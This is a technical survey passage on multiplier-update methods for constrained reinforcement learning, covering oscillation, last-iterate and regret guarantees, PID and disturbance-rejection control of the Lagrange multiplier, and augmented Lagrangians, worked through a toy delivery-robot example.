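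Simsir and colleagues cap the multiplier. They prove that as long as λ has not hit the cap, the measured cost, averaged over N updates, exceeds the budget by at most

d(λ_max − λ₀)/(ηN),

where λ_max is the cap, λ₀ the initial multiplier and η the step size. The excess has to fade because λ has only limited room to rise. But their update divides the violation by d, so a single update can lower λ by at most η, and going from the cap to zero takes at least λ_max/η updates. A lower cap makes unwinding quicker, but with a cap below λ* the penalty may be too weak to enforce the budget. Simsir and colleagues acknowledge that temporary violations can still occur, and that results can depend on the cap and on the speed of the multiplier.

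A large multiplier can destabilise the policy update. A gradient step moves away from the optimum when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. Suppose the delivery robot's contacts rose with its speed x as x²/4. The curvature of the penalised objective would then be 1 + λ/2, so at a policy learning rate of 0.1 the updates would diverge once λ passed 38. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole policy objective by 1 + λ to keep the steps a consistent size, both in the standard multiplier method and in their own.

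With plain gradient steps, this rescaling slows the policy down when λ is high, which reduces the damping. In the original delivery task, it cuts the effective policy rate near λ = 6 to a seventh and the damping ratio from 0.5 to 0.19. The first cost peak falls from 7.3 contacts to 6.8, but λ climbs to almost 13 and the cost stays over budget for more than 70 rounds. An optimiser such as Adam would remove much of this slowdown because it normalises the policy's gradients.

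Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state can also lose penalties it has learned. When the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on those states can erase the penalties for hazards elsewhere. A policy that has learned to avoid a hazard stops producing data about it, so the penalty that kept the policy away may disappear while the hazard is still there.

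## Why meeting the budget on average does not guarantee a safe final policy

A multiplier can keep oscillating even if the policy re-optimises fully in every round. This happens to the delivery robot with speeds 0, 4 and 10 and a budget of 7 contacts. Its best speed is 10 while λ is below 3, and 4 once λ is a little above 3. If λ starts at 2 and the step size is 0.5, the robot first drives at speed 10, and the excess of 3 contacts raises λ to 3.5. It then drives at speed 4, and the slack of 3 contacts lowers λ to 2 again. The two speeds alternate until training ends. A smaller step size doesn't help, because λ eventually crosses 3 just as often.

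One could make three claims about this robot:

1. The average over training meets the budget. This is true, because the policies visited average 7 contacts.
2. The executed trajectory meets the budget. This is true if the robot keeps updating λ while it works, because its contacts per trip then average 7 in the long run.
3. The last iterate meets the budget. This is false if training stops on a round at speed 10, because the robot then makes 10 contacts on every trip.

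Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically establish only that the budget is met on average. The guarantees apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random. They object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly. The delivery robot averages 7 contacts if it draws a new policy before each trip, but if it draws once and keeps that policy, it has an even chance of being 3 contacts over budget on every trip.

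Averaging the parameters of the stored networks is not a substitute. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried this on a two-state problem, and the averaged network did not converge, although averaging worked when they represented the policy exactly. They also show that averaging results over training runs can hide instability. When they trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit, the average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the robot switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Training often ended at one of these extremes.

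### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a small example in which the multiplier method cannot settle. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Each region has a separate cost of 1 for every step the agent spends outside it, and the budget for each region is two thirds of the steps.

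The best policy is to toss a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

Under the Lagrangian, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. No choice of these weights makes it learn the required behaviour. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. That leaves half for the two regions, which together need two thirds. If either weight is above 1, the agent goes to the region with the larger weight and stays there. If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent never visits the region with the lower weight. The required policy is optimal only if λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then every step gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

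This can happen even though the duality gap is zero. With weights of 1, the penalised problem has the value 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the best return under the constraints. The weights are therefore optimal multipliers, but they don't determine the policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires a random policy. When it does, the penalised problem at λ* must have several optimal policies, and some of them may break the constraints. The original delivery robot has no such ties because its return curve gives a single best speed for each λ.

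Their main theorem concerns an agent that acts in blocks of steps, always uses a policy that is optimal for the current λ, and updates λ after each block. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each block gives an unbiased measurement. Under these assumptions, the trajectory meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its return falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible difference between a one-step reward and its requirement. In the monitoring problem B is 2/3, so with a step size of 0.5 the return could be up to 0.11 below the best return of 0.33.

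The theorem does not show that any policy in the sequence is close to optimal, so it gives no guarantee for a policy deployed by stopping the updates at some point. It also does not limit how far the agent may stray over a particular stretch of time. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the monitoring problem with this step size, the probability of staying in region 1 jumped between 0 and 1 as λ₁ crossed 1, even though the agent spent a third of its time there on average over the whole run.

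### Running the multiplier at deployment

One remedy is to keep updating λ after training and give the policy λ as an input. During training, states and multipliers are drawn at random, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the reward weighted by those multipliers, so the network learns what to do at every λ. At deployment the network's parameters stay fixed, but λ starts at zero and changes with the measured shortfall. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ tracks how far the agent's time in region 1 has fallen short of the requirement, and the agent goes there once λ₁ is large enough.

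An ordinary primal-dual method could also keep running after deployment, but it would have to relearn the other behaviour at each switch. In one run on the monitoring problem, λ₁ passed 1 near block 382,000, but the policy didn't change until near block 390,000. λ₁ kept growing during the delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the remedy on a continuous map with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The task had no reward to maximise, so it tested only whether the agent met its constraints.

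The approach suits monitoring, where an agent can make up for a missed visit later, but it is less suited to limiting harm. With λ starting at zero, the delivery robot would begin each deployment at full speed and slow down only after it had made too many contacts. A better starting value would reduce this problem, but the robot with three speeds would still alternate between 4 and 10 contacts. The method also requires reliable cost measurements during deployment, and a deployment long enough for the average to be meaningful.

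### Cancellation in regret bounds

Theorists often measure learning by regret, the total error over all K episodes. For the constraint, two versions are in use:

weak regret = Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

strong regret = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d),

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. In the weak version, slack in one episode cancels a violation in another. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot that alternates between 4 and 10 contacts under a budget of 7 has a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 1,500.

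A method can therefore have a good bound on weak regret and still violate the constraint in every second episode. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) add that the underlying algorithms do oscillate, so the problem is not just a loose analysis. They compare the oscillation to crashing a vehicle into a wall and then driving too cautiously in the next episode to compensate. Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether any Lagrangian method could make strong regret grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

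*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first positive answer. Its algorithm first runs a policy known to be safe to learn how the environment behaves. It then explores using the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty. With high probability, its strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from constants and logarithms, for both the constraint and the objective. This means at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. If the hidden constant were 1, at most 200 of 10,000 episodes would exceed it by half a contact or more, and at most 2,000 of a million.

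The constant is not 1, and the guarantee requires more information than usual: the designer must already have a policy that is strictly within budget and know how much slack it has. Halving the slack quadruples one term in the required length of the first phase. The theory covers only finitely many states and actions, and each policy update involves a harder problem than ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper removes the need for a known safe policy, although one must still exist, and gives the first primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than K.

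Even with a bound on strong regret, the policy from the last episode might be one of the few that violate the budget. A last-iterate guarantee applies to that policy, but it may allow many violations earlier in training.

### Regularised updates

One way to make the last policy converge is to change the Lagrangian so that it has a single solution. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to it:

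L(π, λ) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when its actions are more random, and τ is a small positive weight. The policy is still trained to maximize the whole expression, and λ to minimize it.

An entropy bonus makes the policy change gradually with λ instead of switching suddenly. Suppose the robot with three speeds has an entropy weight of 10, and λ has no extra term. The robot then chooses each speed with probability proportional to exp(score/10), where the score is the return minus λ times the contacts. λ now settles at about 2.6, with the same step size of 0.5 that made it alternate before. The robot drives at speed 10 on 53 per cent of trips, at speed 4 on 42 per cent, and stays parked on the rest. This single random policy averages 7 contacts, and its return is 40 instead of 41 because parking earns nothing. In the monitoring problem, the entropy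 bonus breaks the tie at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 in favour of the most random policy, which tosses a fair coin at every step, as the task requires.

The λ² term damps the multiplier but leaves a small violation. It shrinks λ slightly at each update, so a positive λ can stay constant only if the cost remains over budget by τλ. With τ = 0.05 and a budget of 4, the original delivery robot would settle at 4.29 contacts. Ding and colleagues prove that a slightly stricter constraint can remove this violation.

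A smaller τ reduces both errors but slows convergence. To bring the last policy within ε of the best return and of the budget, Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and the step size in proportion to ε⁴. The number of iterations then grows as 1/ε⁶. Later work covers several constraints and improves the rate. The table follows Lu and colleagues, who compare methods by the number of policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

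| Method | Growth of the bound | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024), episodes of fixed length | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised method | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per round | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy solved accurately each round | 1/ε² | 4 times |

These are upper bounds, so actual runs may be much faster. Lu and colleagues also drop an assumption used in many earlier proofs, that an episode can begin in any state. Their algorithm finishes by training a policy from scratch against the final λ. This helps because, with entropy, each λ has only one best policy. It would be useless in the plain monitoring problem, which has no entropy term. The proofs cover finite problems and policies built from fixed features, so none of them guarantees that a neural-network policy will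 end within budget.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods change the update instead of the objective. They replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁ − d)),

where Cₖ is the cost in round k. With a budget of 4, a cost that has risen from 5 to 6 counts as an excess of 3 instead of 2. A cost that has fallen from 6 to 5 counts as no excess at all, so λ stops rising while the cost is already on its way down.

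The effect is clearest when no curvature damps the oscillation. If the delivery robot's return were 10x, and the speed and the multiplier both had a learning rate of 0.1, simultaneous updates would make the swings grow by about half a per cent per round, while optimistic updates of both would shrink them by about the same percentage.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the policy update or only the multiplier update optimistic is not enough in general, so developers have to change the policy's learning algorithm as well as the multiplier's. With neural networks, the previous gradient comes from different samples, so subtracting it directly can be misleading. Their algorithm, ReLOAD, keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates it and the current network on the same data.

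In the walking task, ReLOAD produced a robot that met the height limit by moving forward on its knees. Across a set of simulated control tasks chosen because they cause oscillation, it had the highest final score of the methods tested, with eight runs each. The score subtracts a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a policy with a high score may still exceed it. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an established benchmark used limits so extreme that oscillation was not a threat, so good results there are weak evidence about last-iterate behaviour. Their convergence proof applies to a version that adjusts the occupancy measure directly, and they acknowledge having no theory for the version that trains policies.

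Ding and colleagues prove that an optimistic method for updating the policy converges, with its error shrinking by at least a constant factor per round. The proof requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that an episode can begin in any state. The factor depends on the problem and may be so close to 1 that progress is very slow. In their experiment, the standard method ended up violating the constraint. The regularised and optimistic methods both met it, and the optimistic one earned a slightly higher return. PID control also avoided oscillation, but its return was far from the best.

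### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of a fixed policy. The λ that minimises the Lagrangian is then 0 if the cost is below the budget and the largest value allowed if the cost is above it. The standard update moves λ towards one of these extremes in small steps. Adding a λ² term makes the response gradual, but the penalty still starts only after a violation.

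Their method, SDLA, starts the penalty earlier. It recalculates λ from each batch of episodes as

λ = β(c + m − d), limited to the range from 0 to λ_max.

Here c is the policy's mean cost, β sets the strength of the response, and m is the average cost with more weight on episodes that have a high return after the penalty. Because m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the solution. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the budget.

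For the delivery robot with a budget of 4, β = 1.5 gives the correct multiplier of 6 at 4 contacts. If the robot moves a tenth of the way to its best speed in each round, its contacts rise to 4 without exceeding it, whereas the standard update let them reach 7.3. This works only because β matches the task. At β = 0.5, the robot would settle at 6 contacts and stay over budget, because the multiplier does not accumulate past violations. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA can reach the exact constrained optimum if β equals λ*/m, but a designer would need to know λ* to calculate that β.

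A strong response can also bring the oscillation back. If the delivery robot re-optimised fully in every round, with β = 1.5 and λ capped at 10, it would alternate between 10 contacts and none. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by requiring the policy and the multiplier to respond weakly enough to each other. A small β makes this requirement easier to meet but raises the bound on the violation that remains at the end.

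In neural-network tests with a budget of 25 and five runs per method, SDLA spent much less of training over budget than PPO-Lagrangian. The share of updates over budget was 6.7 per cent against 38.7 per cent on Ant, and 13.0 per cent against 41.7 per cent on Walker2d. SDLA's multiplier, λ, moved about ten times as far per update, so the improvement did not come from slowing it down. Final returns on Ant were almost the same, at 3,200 against 3,206, with average costs of 19.7 and 22.5.

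Starting the penalty early explains part of the improvement. On Ant, a variant whose penalty starts when cost reaches about the budget was in violation for 52.9 per cent of updates, compared with 24.8 per cent for one whose penalty starts at about half the budget. The full method, SDLA, also responds to the current mean cost, and it reduced violations to 6.7 per cent. On Swimmer, starting early by itself reduced violations only from 77.9 to 74.1 per cent of updates. SDLA reduced them to 27.1 per cent, and its final average cost was 20.4, within the budget.

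## PID control of the multiplier

PID control accumulates past violations, as the standard update does, and also responds immediately to the current cost, as structural dual adaptation does. Engineers have long used it to hold machines at a set temperature or speed. A PID controller sums three responses to an error: one proportional to its current size, one to its sum over time (the integral), and one to its rate of change (the derivative). Stooke and colleagues applied this rule to λ in 2020, after observing that the standard update is the integral response alone.

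### The algorithm

The designer chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The accumulated excess I and the previous cost C_prev both start at zero, and each round of training has five steps.

1. Measure the cost C and compute the excess Δ = C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, C − C_prev).
3. Replace I by max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store C as C_prev, and improve the policy on (return − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).

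Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the standard update, with K_I as its step size.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, changes λ as soon as the cost changes. Suppose the integral term contributes 6 and the delivery robot is 2 contacts under budget. With K_P = 1, λ drops to 4 at once. The standard update with a step size of 0.1 would need ten rounds at that cost to lower λ as far.

The proportional term alone can't hold the robot at its budget of 4 contacts, because the term falls to zero when the excess does. With K_P = 1 and no integral term, the robot would settle at 7 contacts, where the excess of 3 produces a multiplier of 3 and a best speed of 7. In general, it would stay 6/(1 + K_P) contacts over budget, so a larger gain reduces the violation but never removes it. The integral term keeps growing until the excess is gone, and then holds λ at 6.

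The floor in step 3 stops earlier slack from offsetting later violations. The delivery robot starts at rest and accumulates about 11 contacts of slack before it reaches the budget. Without the floor, it could then exceed the budget by a total of 11 contacts before the integral term added any penalty. The floor in step 4 is also needed because the proportional term is negative under budget and could otherwise make λ negative, which would reward contacts.

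The derivative term responds only to rising cost. If it also responded to falling cost, a robot going from 10 contacts to 8 would have its penalty cut while still far over budget, which would slow its return to the budget. The term can also act while the cost is within budget, so it can slow a rapid rise before the cost exceeds the limit.

### Damping in the delivery example

With a proportional term, the robot's excess y = x − 4 satisfies

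y″ + a(1 + K_P)y′ + aK_I y = 0,

where a is the policy's learning rate. The proportional gain appears only in the friction. With a and K_I both at 0.1, a gain of 1 doubles the friction and raises the damping ratio from 0.5 to 1, the value at which oscillation stops.

| Proportional gain | Damping ratio | Peak contacts | Lowest contacts afterwards | Rounds until the cost stays within 0.1 of the budget |
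|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 72 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 4 | 112 |

Simulating the algorithm round by round gives peaks within 0.05 of these. With a gain of 1, the simulated cost peaks at 6.25 in round 14, compared with 7.32 in round 17 for the standard update. Slowing the standard update enough to stop the oscillation would raise the peak to 8.4. The proportional term therefore removes the trade-off between oscillation and overshoot that comes with adjusting only a single learning rate.

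It does less to reduce total harm. Once the robot has settled, the whole multiplier of 6 comes from the integral term, so the excess must still add up to 60 contacts per episode over training. The standard update accumulates about 72, because λ overshoots and has to come down again. With a gain of 1 or more, the cost also approaches the budget from above without dipping below it, so every later policy violates the budget slightly. A gain of 3 makes this approach much slower.

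A derivative gain of 5, added to a proportional gain of 1, makes the simulated robot reach the budget in round 7 instead of round 5. The peak falls only from 6.25 to 6.04, because the derivative term fades as the cost levels off. At a gain of 10, λ jumps between about 7 and 0 in alternate rounds on the way up, even though the cost measurements contain no noise.

For a policy with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix, where g is the excess cost and β is the strength of the term. This addition is never negative in any direction, whatever the shape of the return and cost, so it would damp the robot whose return is 10x, which has no friction of its own. The quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect. The derivative term is less reliable because it weakens the existing friction along with the force towards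 the constraint, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, using PPO and a policy network with memory. The budgets were 25 for PointGoal1, where a simple robot moves to a series of goals, and 50 for CarButton1, where a car presses buttons. For the four-legged Doggo robot, they used 50 on DoggoGoal2 and values from 50 to 200 on DoggoButton1. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a budget of 200 permits unsafe behaviour on a fifth of steps. Even so, unconstrained PPO exceeded all of these limits.

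The cost oscillated or overshot in most environments under the standard update. On DoggoButton1, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The researchers then varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude on all four tasks, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1 and four runs per setting. They scored each setting by its final return and by the sum of max(0, C − d) over all training iterations. This sum has the same form as strong regret, so safe iterations do not offset unsafe ones.

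On DoggoGoal2, adding proportional control produced combinations of high return and low total violation that integral control alone did not reach at any gain. On all four tasks, it reduced total violation when the integral gain was below about 0.1. At higher integral gains, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

A very fast integral term also controlled the cost, but it reduced return. On DoggoButton1 with a budget of 200, an integral gain of 0.1 removed the oscillations but led to lower long-term returns than a gain of 0.001 combined with proportional control. With the higher gain, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swung between its extremes, so the policy learned almost entirely from cost in some updates and almost entirely from reward in others. With proportional control, the weight stayed fairly steady and the policy could learn about reward at every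 iteration.

On DoggoButton1, adding the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control. In two further tests, the researchers raised the budget after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually to the new limit, which could give someone monitoring the system during training more time to intervene.

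Measured costs are noisy, so the algorithm in these experiments also smoothed its inputs. The proportional term used a moving average that kept 95 per cent of its previous value at each iteration, and the derivative term compared costs 15 iterations apart. Such an average lags the measured cost by about 19 iterations, which is longer than the delivery robot's cost takes to rise from the budget to its peak. This much smoothing helps only if the cost oscillates much more slowly than the robot's does.

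### Rescaling the gradients

Because λ is measured in return per unit of cost, gains that suit one task may fail on another. If every reward is multiplied by ten, all three gains must be too to produce the same training. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ limits the size of policy updates but doesn't remove the need to rescale the gains.

Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes:

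β = ‖∇R‖/‖∇C‖.

The policy then follows (∇R − λβ∇C)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal influence on the update, whatever their units. The researchers tested this on PointGoal1 with an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional gain of 0.1, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, and training differed greatly across the three reward scales. With rescaling, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical. An alternative that measured how far each objective would change the policy's behaviour also worked, though less uniformly.

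Rescaling also changes what λ measures. At a constrained optimum, the reward gradient equals the shadow price of cost times the cost gradient, so β equals the shadow price and λ settles at 1. For the delivery robot with a budget of 4, β is 6 and λ is 1, and the designer has to multiply them to get the shadow price.

Rescaling has a further side effect in the delivery task, where a single parameter controls both return and cost. The two gradients then balance at λ = 1 at every speed, so the robot no longer slows down by itself as it approaches its best speed for a given λ. Under integral control alone, this removes the damping, and the swings would never die out. A proportional gain of 1 would restore a damping ratio of about 0.87. A neural network has many parameters and need not behave this way. Stooke and colleagues also tried rescaling with integral control alone and found that training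 was roughly similar across reward scales.

### Proportional control outside reinforcement learning

The same controller works for constrained training in general. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, drop the derivative term and add optional smoothing to the proportional one. Without smoothing, and away from the floor at zero, λ changes in each round by

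K_I Δₖ + K_P(Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁).

λ rises faster than under the standard update when the violation is growing, and more slowly when it is shrinking. If the violation falls below K_P/(K_P + K_I) of its previous value, λ falls even though the constraint is still violated. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, this happens when the violation shrinks by more than about 9 per cent in one round. The optimistic multiplier update described earlier is the special case in which the two gains are equal.

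This formula also explains why momentum, which speeds up ordinary neural-network training, works badly for multipliers. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the usual positive momentum is equivalent to their smoothed controller with a negative proportional gain. For instance, a step size of 0.1 with a momentum of 0.9 corresponds to an integral gain of 1 and a proportional gain of −9. The negative gain makes the multiplier rise faster when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing.

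One experiment compared the standard update, several momentum methods, Adam and the proposed controller on a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers, tuning each by grid search. Only the proposed controller converged to the right multipliers. It needed a proportional gain of at least 1, and larger proportional gains widened the range of integral gains that worked.

A second experiment trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30 per cent of the parameters in each layer active. The standard update overshot, leaving layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit. The controller brought every layer to between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and raised test accuracy from 84.1 to 86.2 per cent. The same proportional gain worked for all layers. But when a single limit applied to the whole network, too large a gain left the model above it.

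A third experiment required a classifier to make positive predictions at equal rates for ten demographic groups. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured violations and destabilised the multipliers. With heavy smoothing, the controller reduced the largest violation faster than the standard update and reached a training accuracy of 92.4 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the standard update. Both methods ended with the same violation of about 1.7 per cent.

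### Remedies for windup

PID control accumulates violations, so windup can still occur, but the proportional term shortens the recovery. If the delivery robot is parked with an integral term of 20, a proportional gain of 1 lowers λ to 16 immediately, so the robot can move again after 15 rounds instead of 25.

A more drastic remedy is to reset λ to zero as soon as the constraint is strictly satisfied. Gallego-Posada and colleagues proposed this method, called dual restarts, in 2022. In the image-classification experiment, restarts prevented the overshoot completely, although the worst layer ended 1.2 percentage points over the limit. But a binding budget requires a positive multiplier, and if one lucky batch of episodes makes a policy look well within budget, the reset removes a penalty that is still needed. Sohrabi and colleagues found that restarts failed on the small classification problem,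 where the important constraints hold exactly at their limits.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, make the integral forget. They tried ordinary PID control and still saw oscillations, which they attribute to the rapid growth of the integral when the constraint is tight and the initial policy unsafe. Their formula replaces the sum with a weighted average:

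I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

Old violations now fade from the integral, but the controller can no longer hold λ at the right value. In a steady state, I equals the current excess, so the integral term only adds to the proportional term. With gains of 1 and 0.1, the delivery robot would settle at about 6.9 contacts instead of 4. The paper's pseudocode also differs from this formula. It adds only the positive part of Δ − I, so the integral can rise but never fall, and correcting windup requires it to fall.

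On two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, the complete method had fewer violations during training and higher returns than several earlier algorithms. It also picked the lowest-cost action from several candidates during exploration and learned deliberately cautious cost estimates, so these results can't be attributed to the integral term alone.

### Active disturbance rejection control

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it from measurements, and sets the control to cancel it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ADRC to λ and replaces the fixed budget d in the controller with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and approaches d over time.

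Substituting their disturbance estimate into the control law gives

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(C − r) + ωk₁∫(C − r) + (k₂ + ω)(C′ − r′) − r″,

where k₁ and k₂ are gains chosen by the designer and ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The first three terms are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller that follows r instead of d. What the method adds is the moving target and a rule that sets ω from the observed cost history.

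The paper claims that PID control and the standard update are special cases of this law. This is algebraically correct, since one can solve for the k₁, k₂ and ω that reproduce given PID gains. But the method requires k₁ and k₂ to be positive. Reproducing the PID baseline from the paper's experiments, with gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, takes a k₂ of about −0.08. The standard update also needs a negative k₂. The stability analysis assumes positive k₁ and k₂ and a simplified model of how λ affects the cost, so it does not cover these cases.

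The moving target can itself overshoot. The delivery robot starts at zero contacts, and its cost initially rises by 1 per round. If the target approaches the budget at a rate of 0.1, which did well in the paper's tests, the target passes 4 contacts after about 7 rounds and climbs to 5.1 before falling.

The experiments compared the methods on simulated cars and other robots, using a cost limit of 25. The table gives results for PPO, averaged over five runs. The first three numeric columns show the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

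| Task | Standard update | PID | Disturbance rejection | Average cost, disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

Disturbance rejection did best on all four tasks, though its average cost over training was above the limit on three of them. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points in most cells. Zhang and colleagues used the same PID gains on every task, whereas their own method adjusted ω during training, so a tuned PID controller might have narrowed the difference.

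The paper's headline figures are larger, with reductions of up to 74 per cent in the violation rate, 89 per cent in the size of violations and 67 per cent in average cost. These figures match the main text's comparison with PID under PPO on RacecarGoal. However, the appendix lists the same results for the new method under a different algorithm and task, TRPO on CarPush, where the reductions relative to PID would be 47, 48 and 30 per cent.

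Some of the improvement comes from staying well below the budget. On a task where a one-legged robot has to limit its speed, disturbance rejection with TRPO cut the share of episodes over budget from 39 to 1 per cent, but its return fell from 1,448 to 1,081. Its average cost was 12, less than half the budget of 25. PID control averaged 24.4, so it satisfied the constraint on expected cost even though many individual episodes went over budget. On a swimming task, though, disturbance rejection improved the return as well, from 27.7 to 35.7.

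Removing either the moving target or the adaptive ω worsened the results on RacecarGoal, but both reduced versions still beat PID. With PPO on CarButton, the version without the moving target did about as well as the full method.

### Three gains or one learning rate

PID control replaces the standard update's single learning rate with three gains to tune, and the 2020 experiments also needed settings for smoothing and for the delay in the derivative. Ji and colleagues warn in their benchmark's tuning advice that the multiplier oscillates if the proportional gain is too large and responds slowly if it is too small. Too large a derivative gain makes the multiplier overreact to noise, and too large an integral gain makes it overreact to past errors. They give similar advice for the standard update, though, because its learning rate also causes oscillation when it is too high and slow convergence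 when it is too low.

Adding settings does not necessarily require more tuning if good values are easier to find. The sweeps by Stooke and colleagues support this for the proportional gain, since both values they tried helped across a wide range of integral gains on all four tasks. The classification experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues is consistent with this. The evidence for the derivative gain is weaker because it consists of a few demonstrations rather than a comparable sweep.

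Other researchers have found little or no benefit. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and the standard update with TRPO, "even after significant tuning efforts". On a task where a car drives to goals, both earned a return of 2.91. PID control had a slightly lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1 per cent of its episodes cost at least 83, compared with 64 for the standard update. In the disturbance rejection experiments, PID control with PPO had fewer episodes over the limit than the standard update on two of the four tasks in the table and more on the other two.

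Weak proportional control may explain part of this disagreement. Both less favourable comparisons used a proportional gain of 0.1, while the main 2020 experiments used 0.25 and 1. In the delivery task, a gain of 0.1 would raise the damping ratio only from 0.5 to 0.55. But the studies may scale rewards and costs differently, so their gains are not strictly comparable. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional gain large enough to have a clear effect, then searching for an integral gain around a learning rate that works for the standard update. If the designer omits the derivative term, this still leaves one main search.

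## Augmented Lagrangian methods

The augmented Lagrangian method, which Hestenes and Powell each proposed in 1969, adds a penalty on the square of the violation to the objective, whereas PID control changes how λ responds to the cost.

### The quadratic penalty

If a policy had to use its budget exactly, so that C(π) = d, the augmented Lagrangian would be

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (ρ/2)(C(π) − d)²,

where ρ is a positive penalty factor. But a budget is an upper limit, and this expression would punish a policy for causing less harm than it may. In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a standard device, a slack variable s ≥ 0 that stands for the unused budget. The constraint becomes C(π) − d + s = 0, and the objective becomes

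R(π) − λ(C(π) − d + s) − (ρ/2)(C(π) − d + s)².

For any policy, the best s is easy to find. The expression is largest when C(π) − d + s equals −λ/ρ. If that would take a negative s, the best choice is s = 0. Substituting the best s gives

L_ρ(π, λ) = R(π) − (1/2ρ)[max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d))² − λ²].

The slope of this expression with respect to C(π) is −max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d)), so the max term acts as the effective weight on cost. The weight is positive once C(π) exceeds d − λ/ρ, so the penalty starts while the policy is still within budget. For the delivery robot with a budget of 4 contacts, λ = 6 and ρ = 3, the penalty starts at 2 contacts, and the weight reaches 6 at 4 contacts and 9 at 5.

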